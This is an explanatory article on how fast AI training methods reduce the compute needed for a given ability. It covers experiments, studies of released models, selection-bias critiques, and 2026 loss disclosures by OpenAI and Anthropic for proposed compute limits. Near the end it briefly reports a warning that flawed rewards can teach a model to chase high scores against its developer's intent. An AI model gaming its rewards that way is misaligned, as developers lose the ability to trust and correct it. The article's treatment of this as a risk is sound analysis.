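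Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two procedures can reverse near the end of training, as the learning rate falls. This is a problem for Sanderson and colleagues, who counted the steps a run took to pass the baseline's final loss, even if the run's learning rate was still high. They also stopped training after 50,000 steps, although a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000.

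For mixture of experts, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the gain. They did not test this technique and took a constant gain of about 2-fold from earlier research. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If these studies are right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the total.

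### Data and later training

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. They cite a large comparison in which most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the creators of one collection claimed a tenfold saving.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports the nearest test at a larger scale, which varied both data and design. It took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest design needed 3.7 times less compute than the oldest (a factor of 1.24 per year), and the newest text collection needed 12 times less (1.51 per year). The 3.7-fold gain from newer designs is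 larger than the 1.33-fold gain in the retro comparison, but still small beside the thousands-fold gain over the LSTM.

This experiment also supports the finding that gains do not multiply. The 2025 design and the 2025 text together improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, but multiplying their separate gains of 3.7 and 12 would give 44. The effects of design and data on benchmark scores mostly added up, so they can look independent when measured in points and overlapping when measured in compute.

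The same post warns that runs of this size may miss the main contribution of model research. Older designs tend to break down in very large runs, and many newer components exist to prevent this. Such a component may save almost no compute in a small model, but in a large one the older method may fail however much compute the developer adds, so the gain has no finite value. Better data may matter less in large models, because they have room to learn from both mediocre and good text.

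Later stages of training could also change which methods work best. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW in pretraining loss narrows as models grow. Models trained with Muon also forget more during fine-tuning, and with enough pretraining data AdamW gives better results after fine-tuning. A method can therefore save compute in pretraining but produce a worse model for a particular use. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, since a model must already solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but no experiment has measured how that gain varies with compute. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

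### Progress without larger budgets

If most past gains needed growing budgets, methods should improve more slowly once budgets stop growing. Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate how much more slowly. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over the LSTM reached a factor of 21,400 at the compute that leading developers used, but it would have reached only 155 at a constant 10^18 operations. The halving time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, and almost all of the factor of 155 comes from the switch to the Transformer.

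This affects proposals to limit AI development by capping the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 operations and restrict research into better methods, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if it falls more slowly when runs stay the same size, a cap would remain effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

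A cap on compute would not necessarily stop people from discovering better methods. According to Sanderson and colleagues, even the larger of the original Transformers took only 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train, far less than a leading model uses today. Researchers can also detect a better slope by comparing several small models, as Gundlach and colleagues did. But small runs don't give them the full benefit, and make it harder to be sure that a slope will continue.

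The past decade may also be a poor guide to what people could find with today's compute. Forethought points out that methods that are useless at 10^18 operations might be very valuable at 10^27, and that researchers have had little time to explore that range. Learning that past gains depended on scale could therefore reasonably raise or lower a forecast of progress under constant compute. Epoch AI likewise considers a compute bottleneck plausible but thinks the evidence for it is shaky.

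The implication is clearer for plans that would slow research into methods while letting training runs keep growing, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as budgets rise. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, and it would be very hard to keep people from finding it.

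## Estimates from models already released

Experiments with small models can measure how much compute a particular change saves, but they leave out most of the gains from better data and post-training, and they are run far below the scale of a leading model. Released models reflect those gains and include models at the leading scale. Researchers can use their scores, release dates and training compute to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score has fallen, without training anything. However, these models weren't designed for comparison, so a newer one usually differs from an older one in methods, data, size and purpose all at once. The developers of many leading models also don't disclose how much compute they used.

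Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Anson Ho, sorts studies of released models into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". In the first kind, researchers draw a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute. In the second, they fit an equation that links performance, compute and date. Their main estimates are that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 60 each year.

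### Lines through the least-compute models

To draw such a line, a researcher picks a score, lists every model that has reached it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less compute than all the earlier ones. The researcher then plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. If the line drops by 1.2 powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, each year.

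Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025) applied this method to language models released since 2023. It took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 |
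| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 |
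| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also took a weighted average on the logarithmic scale, giving more weight to thresholds with better data and none to the last three. This average was 57 times a year (rounded to 60 in the title), a halving time of two months.

The median is a much safer figure than the weighted average, which would drop from 57 to about 25 without a single threshold, the score of 45. The lines are also based on very few models. At a score of 10, removing one of the three models and redrawing the line can give anything from 1.15 to 10 million times a year, depending on which model is removed.

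The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. The two companies were already using different methods, and the less efficient one released its model first, so the drop in compute does not reflect a tenfold improvement discovered that week.

### Do Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result?

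A reader was wrong to object that the high rate came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44. Without Grok 3, the line for a score of 45 was still implausibly steep, at over 3,000 times a year. The reader withdrew the objection but noted that the drop in the average was large for the removal of two models.

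The objection's reasoning still holds, though. Suppose that in January the most efficient developers could reach some score with 10^25 operations, and that the number they need falls threefold each year. A wasteful developer is the first to reach the score, that same month, using 4 × 10^25 operations. A year later, an efficient developer reaches it with 3.3 × 10^24. The line on the graph falls 12-fold in a year, although the best methods have improved only threefold.

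Missing models can have the same effect. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5 have no compute estimate. But GPT-4 scored 21.5, so it used far more compute than a score of 5 required, and the line for that score starts too high. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and may have used less compute, but its compute is also unknown.

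Errors in the compute estimates tend to pull the line down rather than cancel out, because a model with underestimated compute will probably end up on the line, while one with overestimated compute will usually drop off the list. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a reduction of about 200 times a year because of wrong figures for a few models.

The scores may favour newer models too. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. The index also includes tasks that involve software tools, which hardly any developer trained models to use in 2023. A 2023 model therefore scores poorly partly because it wasn't trained for these kinds of tests.

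As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it on most tests with 7.8 × 10^23 training operations, 11 times fewer. At that rate, the computation needed would fall about 46-fold a year. Unlike the older model, the newer one reasons at length before it answers, but the versions without post-training were also about equally capable. Because one company made both models, the comparison isn't distorted by differences in efficiency between developers. However, it covers only one pair, and Scher picked models that were unusually efficient for their time.

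### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's rate is a rate of catch-up, which measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls once someone has reached it. Forecasters often want to know instead how fast better methods would raise the best available performance if compute stayed the same. That requires estimating, for example, how well the methods of 2023 would have done with the compute of 2025, and released models rarely provide evidence about such counterfactuals.

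Catching up is easier in that followers know the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader got it, and can train on the leader's outputs. But better methods could matter more for the leaders if extra compute helps them less and less. Scher did not try to settle which rate is higher.

The reader suggested reporting two rates of catch-up, one for matching Grok or Llama and one for matching the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because an average would not accurately describe either. There is not enough data to do this, since few of those companies' recent models have reliable compute figures.

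Scher and the reader ended up with fairly similar forecasts of how much less compute the most efficient model would need, by September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model from September 2025. Scher's central forecast was a 20-fold fall and the reader's was about 13-fold. The reader thought the measured fall would overstate real progress in methods, but agreed that the older figure of 3 times a year was too low for catching up to an existing model.

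### An equation for image recognition

Researchers can fit an equation to every model in the data, instead of drawing a line on a graph through only the few that set records. To do so, they have to assume how compute, data and time combine.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such an equation to published results from over a hundred image-recognition networks. It treats accuracy on ImageNet as the product of two fractions, one for compute and one for data:

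accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies the fractions, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. With compute and data in multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012, the best fit was

c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data).

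For AlexNet, the terms for year, compute and data are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783), or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%. The equation predicts 73% for a 2017 network with the same compute and data, and the increase from 61% comes entirely from better methods.

The rate of compute reduction comes from comparing the coefficients on year and compute. One year of better methods adds 0.159 to c, the same as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The compute needed therefore halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data, and the halving time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 per year, with a range of 1.4 to 10.

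They also estimated how much of the rise in accuracy came from better methods. The estimate depends on whether they change the methods or the compute first, so they tried every order and averaged the results. Better methods accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, which were trained on the same images. The share was 25% from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L, which used far more compute and data.

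The equation assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this because they had too few networks from the early years to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that progress was steady.

### An equation for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, extended the approach to language. They gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of Wikipedia text and one of mostly newspaper text, and had enough information to use 231 of them. Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. They assumed that better methods make each weight and each token go further every year:

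L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β.

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates of efficiency for weights and tokens. If h is 0.5, for example, a model trained a year later does as well as one trained with the earlier methods on e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as many tokens. The equation has no floor, because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor hardly changed the halving time.

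Training compute is proportional to the number of weights (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so savings in the two multiply. If better methods halved the weights needed every 24 months and the tokens needed every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which people usually round to 3.

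Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept the ones that best predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, but their combined interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions let the exponents change over time, as they would if newer methods gained more from added scale, and these predicted the data almost as well as the preferred version. The data from released models therefore could not show whether savings grow with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues later tested in experiments.

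The choice between these versions greatly affects how much credit the Transformer gets. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to it from earlier designs was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, which accounts for about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Their equation gave every Transformer the same proportional reduction in loss. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the slopes differ, gave the Transformer much more credit.

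The equation also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data, because either one lowers the number of tokens needed. Researchers may also have gradually adopted testing methods that give lower losses, although Ho and colleagues think this effect is too small to explain the trend.

### Where the 22,000-fold total comes from

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* also claims that better methods reduced compute requirements 22,000-fold. This total covers 2014 to 2023, because 2014 is the year of the earliest model in the data whose training compute is known. At the 7.8-month halving time from the ten best equations, a 22,000-fold fall takes about 9.4 years, which fits that period. People often attach the total to 2012 to 2023 instead, but halving every 8 months for 11 years would give a factor of about 90,000.

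Ho and colleagues call the calculation a naive extrapolation. They did not directly observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data. To do so, they would have needed an early model trained with enormous compute to compare with a modern model trained with very little. The total is also extremely sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, the 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months gives gains from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold.

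Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012. An 8-month halving time over the same period leaves a factor of nearly 30 unexplained. Comparing their figure with the 22,000-fold gain leaves a factor of only 6.5, because the two gains cover different periods. The yearly rates, 2.1 for the gain they could explain and 2.8 for the 8-month halving time, are easier to compare and do not look so far apart.

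### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of whether a model can write software or solve mathematics problems. Benchmarks test these abilities, but each one is useful for only a few years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would many better models. A recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense from 2019.

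*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, links such tests together through the models that have taken several of them. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

score = σ(s × (C − D)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 1.5 would score 18%, and one with a capability of 2.5 would score 82%. When a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, scores rise sharply over a narrow range of capability, so the slope is high.

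The researchers chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is, so the researchers could compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units, which is why its scores are around 150.

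This assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, which works fairly well on average but has clear exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Models will therefore get higher capability estimates if their developer concentrates on abilities that many benchmarks test.

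Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the estimates, even though every model's answers would stay the same. New benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most models so far have failed them. The researchers also tested whether developers had inflated their scores by optimising for the benchmarks they like to report. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

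However, a small error in capability becomes a large error in compute. At the central estimate of how capability grows with compute, explained in the next step, 0.12 units of capability is equivalent to doubling a model's training compute.

### From capability to compute

To estimate the rate of compute reduction, the Rosetta Stone researchers assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

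C = k × ln F + q.

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and q measures the quality of a model's methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k).

The estimate of k comes from families of models, each trained by one developer in the same way at several sizes, so that the models within a family differed mainly in compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The slope k averaged 0.168 across the three families. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

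This result depends heavily on a slope that comes from 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20× a year. A low slope raises the rate in two ways. If adding compute improves performance only slightly, better methods must account for more of the past improvement, and matching any given improvement with compute alone would take much more compute. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

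Other ways of analysing the same data give quite different answers:

| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from all models together, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models together, models with the best methods | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Slope from the Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Slope from the Llama families, models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 |
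| Lines through the least-compute models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Slope and yearly progress fitted at the same time | 20 | 7 to 40 |

Fitting all models together makes the slope too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the slope includes the effect of both. The rates of 2.7 and 3.5 are therefore probably too low. Adding release date to the equation should correct this, and it raises the rate to 20. But compute has risen so closely with release date that the fit can't reliably separate their effects.

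The lines give no more consistent estimates here than in Scher's analysis. The researchers grouped models into bands of similar capability instead of counting every model above a threshold. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave an estimate of 300 times a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which mostly overlaps with it, gave 10. The researchers consider this method less reliable than their main one and put it in an appendix. Scher disagrees because the main method takes its slope from just 12 models, fewer than the lines use. Both views are reasonable, and neither method has enough data to show which is more reliable.

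### Do better methods go with more compute?

The equations for image recognition and language models, and the Rosetta Stone fit that adds release date, assume that all developers in the same year have equally good methods, apart from random variation. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly distort the results, because some developers have better methods than others and decide how much compute and data to use partly on that basis. The main method in the Rosetta Stone paper does not make this assumption, since it estimates q separately for each model.

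Whitfill shows the effect in a simplified version of the equation from Ho and colleagues, with data as the only input:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − γ × t − β × ε.

Here β measures how much the loss falls with more data, and γ measures how much it falls with each year of general progress. The rate of progress is γ/β. The last term, ε, is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Researchers can't observe ε, so they have to fit the equation without it.

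If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their losses are low for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress too low. Both errors reverse if developers with better methods use less data.

Developers with better methods may use more data or less. A company with an excellent data team may have both more data and better methods. But a company whose methods put it ahead may see no need to pay for a larger training run, while a rival with worse methods uses extra compute to keep up, as people believe happened with Grok 3. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data and 93% when they went with less. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

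To see whether the real estimates might be too high or too low, Whitfill compared two values of β. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give about 0.37, and Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the difference came entirely from this bias, their estimated rate would be about nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. Applying this correction to compute as a whole would make the halving time about six years instead of eight months, and the yearly factor about 1.1 instead of 2.7.

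A correction that large is hard to believe. The experiments measure how quickly loss approaches a floor, while Ho and colleagues' equation has no floor, which alone makes its β much smaller. For a model so large that the term for N vanishes, the Chinchilla formula reduces to L = 1.69 + 410.7 / D^0.28, where 1.69 is the floor. Increasing the training text from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.93 to 2.03. Fitting those two losses without a floor would give a data exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.28. Leaving out the floor also shrinks γ, so the rate γ/β need not change much. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

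Retraining experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In the experiments described earlier, the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, even with the training text held fixed. That rate is well above 1.1 but also well below 2.7, so the 2024 estimate may still be somewhat too high.

Ho, who led the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". According to Epoch AI, Whitfill also found a bug in the 2024 study's code. Fixing it changed little, but the interval calculated from updated data is much wider, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Ho still believes that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, partly because different approaches all suggest that such rates are possible. But Ho acknowledges that the approaches mostly share the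 same weaknesses, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

### An estimate from the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used another measure of ability, METR's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

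Like the Rosetta Stone paper, Whitfill and colleagues started with families of models that share the same methods, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon grew roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.45. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which at that exponent takes about 14 times as much effective compute. If actual training compute grew about fourfold a year, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5.

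The slopes were similar in both families, as expected if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. But the comparison covers only two families, and the trend flattened for the largest models. Much of the flattening disappeared once the researchers accounted for Llama's unusual training, in which small and large models were trained on the same amount of text. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores because METR had not run its full tests on these models. The calculation also assumes that a slope measured in models from 2024 also held in 2019.

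### The range of published rates

| What researchers measured | Main yearly factor | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Loss of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Length of software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Capability on many benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Artificial Analysis index, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 57 | 2 to 30,000 |

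Some of the difference is real, because these studies cover different things. The estimate of 2.7 for language models leaves out post-training, which greatly improved recent models. Scher's figure includes post-training and learning from stronger models, and covers only the years when both became common. It also measures catch-up, while the Rosetta Stone's main estimate follows the most capable models.

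But the choice of method can matter just as much. "Rosetta Stone" reports central rates from 2.7 to 20 for the same task and period, all from a single collection of scores. A difference between 6 and 16 in two separate studies is therefore weak evidence that progress was faster in one setting than in the other.

Researchers who have reviewed all this evidence give very wide ranges. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day. One case Ho cites suggests a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year, based on comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models. Training gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as training GPT-3 had five years earlier,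 but it does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### What the spread means in years

Suppose that training a model with some ability takes 10^26 operations today. The time until 10^23 operations are enough depends on the rate:

| Yearly factor | Years for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 60 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 1.3 |

The rate at which compute requirements fall matters for any rule that limits training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size and keep large groups of AI chips under inspection. As methods improve, a dangerous model might need less compute than the limit allows, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Eventually such a model might need so few chips that inspectors could not find them all. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed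 falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and argues that governments hoping to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research into better methods as well.

The rate of catch-up is the right one for setting a limit on computation, because it shows how soon someone else could reproduce a known ability. Estimates of this rate are also the noisiest. To keep its limit equally strict, a government would have to cut it by two-thirds every year if the computation needed falls 3-fold a year, or by nearly 30% every month if it falls 60-fold a year.

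Both calculations assume that the trend continues through a 1,000-fold fall in the computation needed for the same ability. Ho and colleagues caution that their results are not compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones, now or in the future, even with every modern technique.

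## Developers' own records of loss, capability and compute

Studies of released models rely on outside estimates of training compute because many leading developers keep the true figures secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the data these studies had lacked. OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on November 22. Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own losses, capability scores and a statement about training compute. The companies were looking for a common measure to use in slowing AI development until safety research catches up. Their figures also matter for measuring how much the compute needed for a task has fallen, because two models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability.

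### The case for loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. He thinks pretraining gives a model its underlying abilities, and later methods such as reinforcement learning draw them out. OpenAI has therefore tracked loss for years, while benchmarks came into and fell out of use.

The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki links losses on this text to new abilities:

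| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Several later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The model that began settling open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking mathematical results |

Pachocki expects further large changes at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The abilities that appeared at the earlier losses were not clear in advance either.

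Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers train and test on different text, so their losses are hard to compare. A loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out gains made outside pretraining, especially those from reasoning in writing. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will represent larger gains in ability.

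The unknown floor alone makes it impossible to convert OpenAI's losses into compute. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, against about 0.91 for GPT-4. If the exponent in the scaling law were 0.1, as in the earlier invented examples, the compute that GPT-4's methods would need to match Astra depends on the floor as follows:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
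| 0.5 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 700 |
| 0.7 | 230,000 |

OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, so the floor must be lower than that, but this doesn't rule out any row. The multiples reflect both better methods and any extra compute OpenAI used.

### A flat curve and a steep one

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

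But the compute needed to reach a given loss can fall while the loss stays flat. If OpenAI had trained a later model to GPT-4's loss with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, its graph would place both models at the same height and wouldn't show the tenfold reduction.

OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also explain part of the flat stretch. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. For example, if the new tokens divided the same code into 5% fewer pieces, a loss of 0.86 per token would become about 0.905. It is unclear whether OpenAI's figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

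One solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested this when Microsoft published a loss for its MAI-2 Base model. The model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use the text. Measuring a reduction in compute requires models with nearly the same loss, like these two, and the training compute of each.

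The loss fell steeply after GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automated research. It doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute, so the fall doesn't show that reaching a fixed loss takes less compute.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on AI development. One reason is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the losses together with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

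| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
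| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. The index scores are easier to compare, although Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings.

GPT-4.5 meets a loss threshold of 0.88 but not an index score threshold of 140, while the reverse is true of o1 and o3. A researcher looking for the least compute needed to reach the threshold would therefore compare different models depending on the measure. Similarly, Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

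The measured rate can change just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months apart and had the same loss. If Anthropic used the same pretraining compute for both, they provide no evidence that the compute needed for that loss fell, so the yearly factor is 1. But the newer model scored 10.5 points higher on the index. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth ten points (an invented figure), the older methods would have needed about 11 times as much compute to match that score, which is equivalent to a factor of 38 a year. This second factor leaves out any extra compute used for reinforcement learning.

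There is also no stable way to convert losses into index scores. According to 凤凰网, METR calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, without a similar acceleration in its index scores. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains that a forecasting survey decided against using perplexity to measure effective compute because perplexity misses improvements such as reasoning. The survey instead asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging each model's economic value relative to the others.

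### What a limit would do to the measure

Kaplan also expects loss to become less reliable if developers agree to a limit on it. People in the NanoGPT contest try to lower a model's loss, but a developer close to an agreed limit would have a reason to make it look higher. For example, it could change how the learning rate falls near the end of training, or train the model on something other than predicting the next token. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that such changes need not weaken the finished model, and that customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Lowering an index score would be harder, because the developer would have to make a worse product or misreport the results.

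If developers did this, the compute needed for a given loss would appear to fall more slowly than it did. A limit could also lead them to use smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, so a larger share of progress would not show up in the loss. Kaplan thinks relying more on reinforcement learning could also be dangerous, since flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developer intended.

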